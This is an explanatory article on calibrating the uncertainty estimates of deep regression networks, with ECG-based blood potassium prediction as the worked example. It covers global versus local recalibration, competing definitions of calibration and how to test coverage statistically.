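# Calibrating the predictive uncertainty of deep regression models: global and local recalibration and how to check each

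## What a regression network says about its own error

A regression model predicts a number, such as a price or the concentration of a salt in the blood. Many deep regression models (neural networks with many layers) also output a second number that estimates how far off the prediction is likely to be. That second number, or the whole probability distribution it represents, is the model's predictive uncertainty. A model is calibrated when its predictive uncertainty agrees with the errors observed later. When they disagree, engineers can recalibrate the model by correcting the uncertainty without changing the trained network. Global recalibration applies one correction to every prediction, while local recalibration lets the correction vary between groups of similar cases.

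One example is predicting blood potassium from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity that takes about ten seconds. The ECG's shape changes when potassium is too high or too low, which can stop the heart. A network that predicts potassium from the ECG would be useful in an ambulance, where nobody can run the blood test. In *Evaluating regression and probabilistic methods for ECG-based electrolyte prediction*, von Bachmann, Gedon and colleagues (2024) trained such networks on 290,889 recordings from 165,508 patients of six Stockholm emergency departments, each with a blood test within an hour of the recording. Potassium averaged 3.99 mmol/l, with a standard deviation of 0.50. One version of the network predicted a variance as well as a potassium level, and its predicted standard deviation averaged about 0.39 mmol/l. The researchers judged these uncertainties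 "not particularly well-calibrated".

The arithmetic below uses a hypothetical patient for whom such a network predicts 4.6 mmol/l with a standard deviation of 0.39 mmol/l, and whose blood test then measures 5.2 mmol/l.

### Two outputs and one loss

The body of the network turns the ECG into a list of features. From these, one head computes the mean μ(x), which serves as the prediction, and another computes the variance σ²(x). Because a variance cannot be negative, designers commonly pass the second head's raw output a through the softplus function, log(1 + eᵃ), which is always positive. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) also adds a small minimum variance. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) traces the two-headed design to work by Nix and Weigend in 1994.

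The two outputs define a Gaussian, the bell-shaped normal distribution. Training adjusts the network so that the true values in the training data have high probability under their Gaussians, which amounts to making the negative log-likelihood small. For one case with true value y, this loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2(x) + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \text{constant}.$$

The second term is large when σ is small compared with the error, and the first term grows with σ regardless of the error. For our patient, whose error is 0.6, the loss without the constant is 0.80 at a predicted standard deviation of 0.3, −0.01 at 0.6, and 0.31 at 1.2. The loss is lowest when σ equals the size of the error, so the network can learn σ without labels for it. Over many cases that the network cannot tell apart, the loss is lowest when σ² equals their average squared error. That would be the right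 value if the training errors were typical of later ones.

Stated uncertainty can also come from elsewhere. A deep ensemble is a set of such networks, which engineers train on the same data from different random starting weights. Its prediction is the average of the members' means, and its variance, in the version that *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task* (2023) uses, is the average of their variances plus the spread of their means:

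$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(\mu_i-\hat\mu)^2.$$

If five networks predict 4.4, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.39, the ensemble predicts 4.6 with a standard deviation of 0.41. Dropout gives a similar spread from a single network. Engineers run the same input many times, switching off random units at prediction time, and measure how much the outputs vary.

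Quantile regression doesn't assume a Gaussian distribution. The network outputs a quantile, such as the level below which potassium should lie in 95% of cases like this one. For this quantile, the training loss, called the pinball loss, is 0.95 times the distance between the output and the true value when the true value is higher, and 0.05 times that distance when it is lower. The total loss is lowest when 5% of the true values lie above the output. A 5% quantile and a 95% quantile together form a 90% interval.

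### From a standard deviation to an interval

In a Gaussian distribution, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, and 95% lies within 1.96. The patient's 90% interval is therefore 4.6 ± 1.645 × 0.39, or 3.96 to 5.24 mmol/l, and the 95% interval is 3.84 to 5.36 mmol/l. The multipliers are easy to mix up because 1.645 also gives a one-sided 95% bound. *Hypuc* (Upadhyay, Bade and colleagues, 2023), the potassium study that introduced a local method of recalibration, uses 1.645 as the Gaussian multiplier for an interval it labels 95%.

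A 90% interval has a nominal level of 90%, which is the share of true values that such intervals are supposed to contain, while coverage is the share they actually contain. If the 90% intervals for 200 new patients contain the blood-test result for 164 of them, coverage is 82% and the model is overconfident. *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task* gives an example with ten cases and a 60% interval, in which six points inside the interval mean good calibration, four mean overconfidence and eight mean underconfidence.

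Coverage records only whether each true value falls inside its predicted interval. The z-score also measures how far the true value is from the prediction. It is the error divided by the predicted standard deviation, here (5.2 − 4.6) / 0.39 = 1.54. If the predicted standard deviations are right, the squared z-scores average 1. The PIT (probability integral transform) value is the predicted cumulative distribution evaluated at the true value, which here is the probability the model assigned to a result of 5.2 or lower. For a Gaussian and a z-score of 1.54, this is 0.94. If the model is calibrated, the PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so one in ten is above 0.9. Unlike the z-score, the PIT value can be used with a predicted distribution of any shape.

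A model can do well on all of these and still be useless. It could ignore the ECG and output 3.99 with a standard deviation of 0.50 for everybody. If potassium levels followed that Gaussian, its 90% interval, from 3.17 to 4.81, would contain 90% of patients but would not distinguish between them. This model lacks sharpness, which means narrow distributions or intervals. Its intervals are 1.6 mmol/l wide, against 1.3 for our patient. Sharpness depends only on the predictions, so we can calculate it before any blood test results come back. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives the usual aim as the sharpest possible forecast subject to calibration.

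### Why the spread comes out too small

The loss fits σ to the training errors, which are smaller than the errors on new data. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) describes a network whose training errors are already very low. Shrinking σ to match them lowers the training loss, but σ is then too small on new data.

Regier (2026) makes this precise in *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation*. If every stated standard deviation is multiplied by a common factor s, the average training loss becomes log s + m/(2s²), plus terms that don't depend on s, where m is the mean squared z-score on the training data before rescaling. This loss is lowest at s² = m. If training has already minimized the loss, no rescaling can lower it, so m must equal 1. A fully trained network therefore looks well calibrated on its training data,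 however badly it does on other data.

Regier also gives the size of the gap. For a fresh outcome drawn at a training input, the expected squared error is higher than for the training outcome by twice the covariance between the training outcome and the prediction. This covariance is positive when fitting has pulled the predictions towards the training outcomes, including their noise. If the typical error is 0.30 mmol/l on training patients and 0.40 on new ones, the network will have learned to predict a standard deviation of about 0.30. Its nominal 90% intervals will then cover 78% of new outcomes, assuming the new errors are Gaussian.

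The problem gets worse with a large enough network, because μ can pass exactly through a training point. The second term of the loss is then zero at that point, and the first falls without limit as σ shrinks. Wong-Toi and colleagues prove, for an idealised version of the problem, that the loss has no finite minimum without regularization, meaning a penalty on complicated functions. Depending on the strength of the penalties, they find two extremes with a sharp transition between them. At one extreme the network fits every training target and leaves no noise, and at the other its predictions are flat and all the variation in the targets is treated as noise.

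In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) trained a two-output network to guess ages from photographs of faces. Its average loss on test data was 27.4, though with wide variation between three training runs. Multiplying all its standard deviations by one factor, fitted on held-out data, reduced the loss to 3.37. By the rescaling formula above, this drop means that typical errors were about seven times the stated standard deviation. Rescaling made little difference for networks trained on two tables of numerical data. On California house prices, for example, the loss went from 0.68 to 0.55. Jordahn and colleagues suspect this is because training on those tables stopped very early, before the network could fit every point.

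Stopping training early helps, but it is a compromise between accuracy and calibration. Regier tracked one network through training on a simulated problem with 200 unknown quantities and 10,000 training cases. Its predictions kept improving for 337 passes through the data, while its calibration got steadily worse. Held-out likelihood was best at pass 278, when the predictions could still improve and the predicted spread was already too small.

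A regression model can understate its uncertainty even without a huge network that overfits. In *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) studied quantile regression in a very favorable setting, a linear model of the correct form with more data than parameters. They proved that an upper quantile with nominal level α covers roughly α − (α − ½)·d/n of new cases, where d is the number of input variables and n the number of training cases. With ten training cases per variable, a nominal 90% quantile covers about 86%.

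This assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. When they do not, the predicted uncertainty may or may not change. When von Bachmann and colleagues added heavy noise to their ECGs, the average predicted standard deviation rose from 0.39 to 0.48 as the errors grew. When they blanked out random stretches of the recording instead, the predicted uncertainty did not reflect the damage.

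### How the spread comes out too wide

The opposite error, predicting too much variance, is less common in single networks, but ensembling can cause it. Suppose each member is calibrated, so that its variance matches its own expected squared error. The averaged prediction has a smaller squared error than the members have on average, and the difference is exactly the spread of their means. The ensemble formula adds this spread to the members' average variance when it should subtract it. In the five-network example the spread is 0.02, so the ensemble's variance is 0.172 while the true squared error averages 0.132, and a nominal 90% interval covers about 94% of cases. Regier makes the general point that averaging can improve the predictions without reducing the predicted variance to match. In practice the members are often overconfident, so the two errors partly cancel, but they need not cancel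 exactly.

Training can also produce a wide spread directly. Each case's gradient with respect to the predicted mean is its error divided by σ², so for the same error, a case with a predicted standard deviation of 0.8 has one sixteenth the gradient of a case with 0.2. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) show that cases the network fits badly at first receive a large σ, which shrinks their gradients and keeps them badly fitted. Their example is a plain sine wave with almost no noise. A two-output network still fitted it poorly after ten million updates, while training on squared error alone found the best fit in a hundred thousand.

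This is a failure of sharpness more than of calibration, since the wide σ may match the poor fit quite well. The problem may also be avoidable. Jordahn and colleagues did not see it when they trained until the predictions stopped improving, and they suggest that earlier reports of it may come from stopping training too soon.

### Three sets of data

Because training errors are misleading, recalibration needs labelled cases that were not used in training. The standard approach uses a training set to fit the network, a calibration set to fit the correction to its predicted uncertainty, and a test set only to check the result.

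A scaling factor fitted to the training data doesn't correct the network's uncertainty. At the lowest training loss, the mean squared z-score on that data is 1, so the scaling factor will also be 1 and change nothing. Testing on the training data would also hide that the intervals are too narrow. In the example with errors of 0.30 on the training data and 0.40 on new patients, the 90% intervals would seem to cover about 90% of patients but would cover only 78% of new ones.

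Merging calibration and test data does subtler harm, which grows with the flexibility of the correction. A single scaling factor can barely overfit a few thousand cases, but a correction with a separate factor for every case could set each squared z-score to exactly 1 and look perfect on that set. Levi and colleagues show that a flexible correction can reach perfect coverage at every nominal level on the data used to fit it, even if the stated uncertainties are unrelated to the errors. They therefore ask that the check use a separate set.

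Many projects also calibrate on the same validation set they used to decide when to stop training. Jordahn and colleagues did so for the networks they rescaled. This leaks a little information, because they chose the stopping point for its low errors on those same cases. The effect is probably slight for a single scaling factor.

A calibration set reduces the data available for training, but for a simple correction the set can be small. In experiments on a molecular property, Jordahn and colleagues found that the rescaled networks performed about equally well across a range of held-out set sizes. When data are scarcer, cross-fitting allows every case to be used for both training and calibration. Regier divides the data into ten parts, trains a predictor ten times with a different part left out each time, and fits the spread to the errors on the parts left out. Each error therefore comes from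 a predictor that was not trained on that case. On three simulated problems, the mean squared z-score on test data was within a few percent of 1, with one exception at 1.15, whereas ordinary training gave values as high as 1.51.

The training and test sets must also contain different patients, not just different recordings. The Stockholm patients contributed nearly two recordings each on average, so splitting the recordings at random would have put some patients in both sets. von Bachmann and colleagues split by patient instead. They used 70% of patients to develop the network and drew a further 20% at random for one test set. A second test set held the remaining 10%, whose first admission came in 2017 or later. Stockholm reorganised its emergency departments during data collection, so the later set, unlike the random one, can be used to check whether the results hold when the mix of patients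 changes.

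## Deciding for which cases the interval must be right

The coverage of a 90% interval depends on which cases we count. We could count all patients, only those for whom the network predicts the same standard deviation, or only those over 80. Each choice gives a different definition of calibration, and a model can meet one while badly failing another.

### One interval for two kinds of case

Suppose a model's errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 in half of all cases and 3 in the other half. The noisy half might be ECGs from a moving ambulance. The model doesn't distinguish between the halves, and its 90% interval is always its prediction ± 3.85.

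| | Error spread | Coverage of ±3.85 | Half-width that would cover 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet half | 1 | 99.99% | 1.64 |
| Noisy half | 3 | 80.1% | 4.93 |
| All cases | | 90.0% | 3.29 on average |

In the noisy half, the interval extends only 3.85 / 3 = 1.28 standard deviations each way, which explains the 80%. The intervals miss about 100 of 1,000 cases, as they should, but nearly all the misses are among the 500 noisy cases. A model that could distinguish the two halves would have the right coverage in both, and its intervals would be narrower on average.

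### Right on average

The weakest requirement in common use is that the PIT values are uniform over all cases:

$$P\big(F_X(Y)\le p\big)=p\quad\text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Here F_X is the predicted cumulative distribution for a case with input X, and Y is the true value. Over all cases, 5% of true values should fall below the predicted 5% quantile, half below the predicted median, and so on. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) points out that intervals between two predicted quantiles then have their nominal coverage. The ±3.85 interval has the right coverage at the 90% level. The quantile condition holds at every level if the model's predicted distribution is an equal mixture of the two Gaussians, centred on the prediction, and we assume that it is.

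Uniform PIT values are a weak requirement because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Levi and colleagues construct a forecaster whose stated uncertainty is random. The true values follow a standard Gaussian. For each case, the forecaster draws an independent number z from the same Gaussian and predicts a Cauchy distribution (a bell curve with very heavy tails) centred on 0 with scale |z|. The ratio of two independent standard Gaussian numbers follows a standard Cauchy distribution, so the PIT values are exactly uniform even though the stated widths are unrelated to the cases. Levi and colleagues also ran an experiment with random uncertainties, with the same result.

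Marginal calibration, another requirement on the average, is met when the mean predicted probability of a value below y, over all cases, equals the share of true values below y, for every y. If the network's probabilities of potassium above 5.5 mmol/l average 2%, then 2% of patients should have potassium above 5.5. Gneiting and Resin show by example that a forecast can have uniform PIT values and fail this requirement, or meet it without uniform PIT values.

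### Right given the stated uncertainty

Levi and colleagues propose comparing only cases that share the same stated uncertainty:

$$E\big[(Y-\mu(X))^2 \,\big|\, \sigma^2(X)=\sigma^2\big]=\sigma^2\quad\text{for every }\sigma.$$

For example, among all patients with a stated standard deviation of 0.39, the squared errors should average 0.39², or 0.152. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (Pernot, 2023) calls this consistency and gives another version, in which the z-scores at each stated uncertainty have a variance of 1.

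To see what it catches, suppose a model states a standard deviation of 1 for a randomly chosen half of the cases in our example and 3 for the rest. The stated variances and the squared errors both average 5 over all cases. But the squared errors also average 5 within each group, although the stated variance is 1 in one group and 9 in the other.

Pernot did something similar by shuffling the correct uncertainties of 5,000 simulated cases. The variance of the errors was still 0.98 times the average stated variance, but the variance of the z-scores was 53.8 because some large errors were now paired with tiny stated uncertainties. The overall z-score variance isn't a safe check either. When Pernot replaced the uncertainties with random values scattered by about 10% around a typical level, both measures were close to 1 (0.97 and 1.02), even though the stated values were unrelated to the size of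 the errors.

A model can satisfy consistency even if it predicts the same uncertainty for every case. In the two-group example, a constant standard deviation of √5 ≈ 2.24 satisfies it because the squared errors average 5. Levi and colleagues recognise this and suggest also reporting how much the predicted standard deviations vary.

Consistency also constrains only the size of the errors, while an interval depends on the shape of their distribution too. If the model turned its stated uncertainty of 2.24 into a Gaussian, its nominal 99% interval would be ±5.76 and would cover 97.3% of cases, so it would miss nearly three times as many as it should. Küppers, Schneider and Haselhoff (2022) state in *Parametric and Multivariate Uncertainty Calibration for Regression and Object Detection* that consistency gives correct quantiles if the predictions are unbiased and the true values are normally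 distributed around them. This normality has to hold across all the cases that share a stated uncertainty. In the example it holds only within each half, so the interval's coverage is wrong.

### Right given the predicted value

The next requirement compares cases that share the same prediction. It has one part for the prediction and one for the spread:

$$E[Y\mid \mu(X)=m]=m,\qquad E\!\left[\left(\frac{Y-\mu(X)}{\sigma(X)}\right)^{2}\Big|\;\mu(X)=m\right]=1.$$

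Among all patients with a prediction of 4.6, the blood tests should average 4.6 and the squared z-scores should average 1.

A consistent model can still give intervals that are too narrow for the cases that matter most. Suppose a network assigns a standard deviation of 0.39 mmol/l to every prediction. Its root-mean-square error is 0.36 for the 94% of patients with ordinary predictions and 0.70 for the 6% with very high ones. The overall error is 0.39, so the network is consistent. But for the patients with very high predictions, who may be in danger, its 90% intervals contain only 64% of the true values.

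### Right given the whole predicted distribution

Auto-calibration compares only cases that received exactly the same predicted distribution F:

$$P(Y\le y\mid F)=F(y)\quad\text{for every } y.$$

With Gaussian outputs, this means that the true values for patients with a predicted mean of 4.6 and a standard deviation of 0.39 should follow that Gaussian. Song, Diethe and colleagues (2019), in *Distribution Calibration for Regression*, applied the idea to recalibrating regression models and proved that it implies correct quantiles on average. If 5% of true values fall below the 5% quantile for every predicted distribution, then 5% do so overall, but the reverse doesn't follow. The same averaging argument shows that an auto-calibrated model is also consistent and right given the predicted value.

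The stated variance should match the squared errors around each case's own prediction, as in Levi and colleagues' condition, not the variance of the outcomes. Gneiting and Resin describe how the two can be confused. Suppose every forecast is perfect and has a standard deviation of 1, while the predicted means themselves vary with a standard deviation of 1. The outcomes then have a variance of 2, although every stated variance is 1.

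An auto-calibrated model need not be informative. A model that ignores the ECG and predicts the same Gaussian for every patient is auto-calibrated if patients' potassium levels follow that Gaussian. The two-group model is auto-calibrated too, as long as noisy cases are equally common at every predicted value, because it predicts the same error distribution for every case and the errors at each predicted value follow that distribution. It therefore meets every requirement so far, even though its intervals cover 80% of cases in the noisy half.

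### Right given the input or group

To catch this failure, we have to look at something other than the model's output. For a group S of inputs, such as noisy recordings or women over 80, the requirement for a 90% interval I(X) is

$$P\big(Y\in I(X)\mid X\in S\big)=0.9.$$

Pernot uses "adaptivity" to mean calibration among cases that share input features. The two-group model lacks it, and so does one of Pernot's simulated datasets, in which the spread of the errors changes with the input but the stated uncertainty is constant. Both have an overall ratio of 1.00. Pernot argues that chemists need adaptivity to rely on the uncertainty for a particular molecule, and that the three most popular checks in the field do not test it.

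Consistency and adaptivity do not imply each other. A model's uncertainties could be calibrated for men and for women, yet be assigned to the wrong individuals within each sex. Only calibration for every distinct input implies all the other requirements, because the predicted distribution is a function of the input.

None of these requirements guarantees coverage among cases that share the same true value, such as patients whose potassium really is 6.5. Even a perfectly calibrated model can have poor coverage for such a group.

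### Which requirement implies which

Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, work out the logical relations between the definitions. Auto-calibration is at the top and implies all the others in their scheme. Uniform PIT values and marginal calibration are near the bottom. In between are requirements that fix one feature of the predicted distribution. Two of them are

$$P(Y\le t\mid F(t))=F(t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(Y\le q_\alpha\mid q_\alpha)=\alpha,$$

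where t is any threshold and q_α is the predicted quantile at any level α (the second formula is for continuous outcomes). The formula with t is threshold calibration. Among patients with a predicted 10% chance of potassium above 5.5, 10% should turn out to be above 5.5. The formula with q_α concerns patients who share, say, the same predicted 95% quantile, and 95% of them should have true values below it. For continuous distributions such as Gaussians, and under some technical conditions, the two are equivalent, and each implies both uniform PIT values and marginal calibration.

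A model can pass several of the weaker tests and still fail a stronger one. Gneiting and Resin give an example with three forecasts, each used equally often, for an outcome that can fall in a low, middle or high band.

| Forecast | Predicted chance of low / middle / high | True chance of low / middle / high |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% / 25% / 25% | 50% / 10% / 40% |
| B | 25% / 50% / 25% | 10% / 80% / 10% |
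| C | 25% / 25% / 50% | 40% / 10% / 50% |

Averaged over the three forecasts, each band has a predicted and a true chance of one third, so the model is marginally calibrated. The PIT values are also uniform. For example, the share below 0.25 is 25% under forecast A, 10% under B and 40% under C, which averages 25%. But someone who receives forecast B and plans for a 50% chance of the middle band will see it 80% of the time. Resin and colleagues also construct a set of six forecasts that meets all the intermediate requirements but isn't auto-calibrated.

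Levi and colleagues' condition is outside this hierarchy. It follows from auto-calibration, but it neither implies uniform PIT values nor follows from them. Küppers and colleagues call the condition the most restrictive definition for regression, which can't be right in general, since a model with a single constant uncertainty can meet it without being auto-calibrated. Resin and colleagues also leave out calibration given the input, following the statistician Philip Dawid's principle that an evaluation should use only the forecasts and the outcomes. The two-group model therefore passes their strongest requirement.

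The stronger requirements are hard to check because they condition on details that few cases share. Suppose we sort 4,000 test cases with Gaussian errors into 20 bins by stated uncertainty. Each bin then holds 200 cases, and its mean squared error is accurate to about 10%. If we also split each bin into 20 by predicted value, each of the 400 cells holds 10 cases, and its mean squared error is accurate only to about 45%. The problem gets much worse when the predicted distributions can have any shape. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (2024) notes that the number of distributions to tell apart grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. Resin and colleagues call auto-calibration "very difficult, if not impossible, to check" in regression. The intermediate requirements can be checked, but each threshold or quantile level needs its own diagram.

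### One name, several meanings

Song et al. and Küppers et al. call a model quantile-calibrated if its quantiles are right on average over all cases. Resin et al. call this unconditional quantile calibration and reserve "quantile calibration" for the stronger requirement that a quantile be right among cases that share its predicted value. A paper that reports good "quantile calibration" may therefore have checked only the average over all cases.

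Threshold calibration has two meanings as well. *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration* (Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses the name for a stronger condition, which Gneiting and Resin formulate as requiring the PIT values to be uniform among cases with the same predicted probability F(t). "Individual calibration" is also used in two ways. Pernot uses it for Levi and colleagues' condition, which pools all cases with the same stated uncertainty. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) uses it for calibration at each single input, which is far more demanding. Readers can tell which meaning is intended from the formula, where the condition after the vertical bar specifies which cases to pool.

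### Why nobody can verify calibration for a single input

Ideally, the interval for each individual ECG would be right 90% of the time. Zhao and colleagues prove that no test on a finite dataset can verify this for an ordinary, deterministic network if inputs never repeat.

Their proof compares two worlds. In the first, patients with exactly the same ECG can have different potassium levels. For this recording, the levels would be spread around 4.6 with a standard deviation of 0.39, as the network predicts. In the second, every possible ECG has one fixed potassium level, drawn in advance from the distribution that ECG has in the first world. If each ECG occurs only once, a dataset from either world contains one draw from each ECG's distribution, so nobody can tell which world it came from. But in the second world the interval for a given ECG is either always right or always wrong, so its coverage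 is 100% or 0% rather than 90%.

Suppose the network passes a test with probability κ in the first world. Averaged over all the ways the levels could have been fixed, it also passes with probability κ in the second, so for at least one of those ways it passes with probability κ or more. In that world the PIT value for each input is a single number, when it should be spread evenly from 0 to 1. Zhao and colleagues measure miscalibration as the average gap between the PIT value's cumulative distribution and the uniform one, and here that gap is at least 0.25 for every input.

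No training method can therefore guarantee calibration for each input, since the guarantee would itself serve as a test. If a group can be any set of inputs, no test can verify calibration for all large groups at once either. In the world of fixed levels, we could split the ECGs into those whose level is above the predicted median and the rest. One of these groups contains at least half of all cases, and its true values all lie on the same side of the median. But we can check calibration for groups named in advance. For example, we have many outcomes for women over 80, so we can count how many fall within their intervals.

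One way to get around the proof is to assume that similar inputs have similar distributions of outcomes. Zhao and colleagues object that this assumption is hard to verify and helps less as the inputs become more complex. Their objection seems fair, but any method that pools neighbouring cases has to make a similar assumption.

Their own solution is to randomise the forecast. The network receives a random number r between 0 and 1 along with the input, and gives a different distribution for each r. Training adjusts that distribution so that the true value falls near its r quantile. One outcome per input is enough to check this. A network could achieve it trivially by predicting very large variances, so training also rewards high likelihood.

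Zhao and colleagues tested this on neighbourhood crime rates. Putting more weight on the calibration term improved calibration in the worst-calibrated fifth of the test data but made the predictions less sharp. Applying a single global adjustment to the trained network improved average calibration but did not help the worst groups.

The property they achieve disappears if the user averages several outputs for the same input, and it makes predictions much less sharp when the outcomes are noisy. A doctor who ran the same ECG twice would get two different intervals. Related results for conformal prediction, a method that produces intervals with coverage guarantees, show that guaranteeing coverage for every input would make the intervals impractically wide.

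### Choosing the requirement from the decision

Since calibration for each input can't be achieved, the user has to choose a weaker form, which should depend on how they will use the interval. Zhao and colleagues discuss a bank that approves a customer if the predicted probability that their creditworthiness is below the required minimum is at most 25%. If the PIT values are uniform, unqualified approvals make up at most a quarter of all applicants, because each unqualified approval has a PIT value below 0.25. Average calibration doesn't limit unqualified customers to a quarter of approvals, although Zhao and colleagues say it does. The bank could approve a quarter of its applicants, all of them unqualified, and still have uniform PIT values.

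Even the weaker bound fails if the mix of applicants changes, and customers whom the bank overrates have a good reason to apply. In a simulation with credit data, Zhao and colleagues compared a forecaster trained for individual calibration with a standard one. The bank earned less with the individually calibrated forecaster when customers applied at random, but more when customers exploited the bank's mistakes.

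Sahoo and colleagues study decisions of this type, which depend on whether an outcome will be above or below a cutoff. Hospital scheduling is one of their examples. They find that a forecaster with average calibration can mispredict what such decisions will cost, and Sahoo and colleagues show that their version of threshold calibration is exactly what is needed to predict the cost correctly. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, generalise the idea for classification under the name decision calibration. For a decision rule δ and a loss ℓ, it requires

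$$E\big[\ell(Y,\delta(F))\big]=E\big[\ell(\hat Y,\delta(F))\big],\qquad \hat Y\sim F.$$

The left side is the average loss the user actually suffers. The right side is the loss the user would calculate beforehand by drawing outcomes Ŷ from the predicted distributions. The two have to agree only for the losses and rules that matter to the user, so the requirement can be much weaker than auto-calibration.

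The same reasoning applies to the simpler requirements. A laboratory that only wants to know how many of next month's intervals will miss needs only average calibration, provided next month's patients resemble the test patients. A hospital that orders a blood test whenever the stated standard deviation exceeds 0.5 needs consistency. So does a car's tracking system that combines several position estimates and gives more weight to the more certain ones. If doctors act only on high predictions, coverage has to be right among high predictions. If the hospital wants to assure women over 80 that their intervals are as reliable as anyone else's, it has to check that group with enough test patients. A coverage estimate near 90% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way with 400 patients, and more than 8 with 50.

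Decisions can be poor even when the interval meets the requirement that fits the decision rule. Suppose that in the two-group example a prediction lies 3 units below a danger limit. The model gives an 8% chance that the true value is above the limit, which is correct on average over all such cases. A user who treats at a risk of 10% or more will treat nobody, and will correctly predict how many untreated patients are above the limit. But the risk is 0.1% in the quiet half and 16% in the noisy half, so half of these patients should have been treated. If the user can tell which recordings are noisy, the interval should also be right for the noisy recordings alone.

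## Checking calibration over all cases together

Average calibration is the easiest requirement to check, because every test case counts towards the same result. It is also a sensible first check, since a model that clearly fails it cannot be auto-calibrated. For a network with Gaussian outputs, the checks need only the prediction, its stated standard deviation and the true value for each test case.

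### Coverage and the calibration curve

*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) describes the basic procedure. We choose several nominal levels, such as 5%, 15%, and so on up to 95%. At each level, we compute the central interval for every test case, leaving equal probability on either side, and find the fraction of intervals that contain the true value. Plotting this fraction, the coverage, against the nominal level gives a calibration curve, which should follow the diagonal.

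The overconfident network from earlier predicts a standard deviation of 0.30 mmol/l, but typical errors on new patients are 0.40 mmol/l. If the errors are Gaussian, its coverage is as follows.

| Nominal level | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 39% | 61% | 78% | 86% | 95% |

The curve lies below the diagonal at every level, with the widest gap near 75%. The area between the curve and the diagonal, called the miscalibration area, is 0.09 here. It is 0 for a calibrated model and 0.5 if the intervals contain all the true values or none of them. The area doesn't show whether the intervals are too narrow or too wide. A network that predicts an uncertainty of 0.40 when typical errors are 0.30 has exactly the same area.

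Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, draw the curve differently, plotting at each level p the share of true values that fall below the predicted p quantile. For the overconfident network, this curve is above the diagonal in the lower half and below it in the upper half, and the area between the curve and the diagonal is only 0.045. Areas from the two kinds of curve are therefore not comparable. The calibration error they report is not comparable with these areas either, because it adds up the squared gaps and so grows with the number of levels.

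The quantile version also reveals bias. Suppose predictions are 0.20 mmol/l too low on average, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.40, and the network predicts a standard deviation of 0.447 for every patient. The squared z-scores average 1, and the 90% intervals cover 90% of patients. But 9% of patients have potassium above their interval and only 1% below it, which matters if high potassium is the danger. The quantile curve would lie below the diagonal almost everywhere.

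### How far chance can move the result

Even a perfectly calibrated model will rarely land exactly on the diagonal. If n independent cases each have probability p of falling inside their interval, the standard error of the coverage is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At a nominal level of 95%, the standard error of the measured coverage is about 0.7 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 2.2 for 100. With 1,000 cases, any coverage between 93.6% and 96.4% is within two standard errors of the nominal level. With 100 cases, a two-sided test at the 5% significance level accepts any coverage from 90% to 99%, and a model whose true coverage is only 90% would pass it 58% of the time.

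We can also estimate the true coverage from the observed coverage. In the first section's example, the 90% intervals contained 164 of 200 blood-test results. A 95% confidence interval for the true coverage runs from about 76% to 87%, so chance is a poor explanation for the shortfall. These calculations assume independent cases. If the test set contains several ECGs from the same patient, their errors are probably similar, and 1,000 recordings give a less precise estimate of coverage than they would if each came from a different patient.

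Checking many levels also raises the chance of a false alarm. Valentin notes that ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would wrongly reject a calibrated model about 40% of the time. The rate for tests across levels is somewhat lower because the levels share the same cases. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of levels, but this makes real miscalibration harder to detect.

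Valentin's alternative is a single Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between the curve and the diagonal. At the 5% significance level, the gap must exceed roughly 1.36/√n, or 0.043 for 1,000 cases. The overconfident network's largest gap is 0.14, so the test would detect its overconfidence more often than not even with 100 cases.

On a very large test set, a strict test can fail a model for miscalibration that few users would care about. With 100,000 cases, the standard error at 95% coverage is 0.07 percentage points, so a model with 94.7% coverage fails. Valentin recommends deciding in advance how much miscalibration is acceptable. Where only overconfidence is dangerous, one can also use a one-sided test, which accepts intervals that are too wide.

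### Reading the PIT histogram

The quantile version of the calibration curve is the cumulative distribution of the PIT values, and a histogram of the same values often makes the type of error easier to see. With ten bins, each should hold about 10% of cases. The overconfident network's histogram is U-shaped, with 17% in each of the two outermost bins and 7.5% in each of the two middle ones. An underconfident model gives a hump in the middle because too few true values fall in the tails of its distributions. Biased predictions shift the PIT values towards 1 if the predictions are too low and towards 0 if the predictions are too high.

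*Homogeneous Stellar Parameters from Heterogeneous Spectra with Deep Learning* (2026) gives real examples from a network that estimates the properties of stars from their light. The histograms mostly indicated that the uncertainties were somewhat too large. The histogram for the logarithm of distance was weighted towards 1, so the network tended to underestimate how far away the stars were.

The same shape can have different causes. Suppose a model's predicted standard deviations are right, but its predicted means are one standard deviation too high for half the patients and one too low for the other half. Each outermost bin then holds about 20% of cases, and the histogram is U-shaped. Widening every interval would flatten the histogram somewhat, but the errors in the means that caused the shape would remain.

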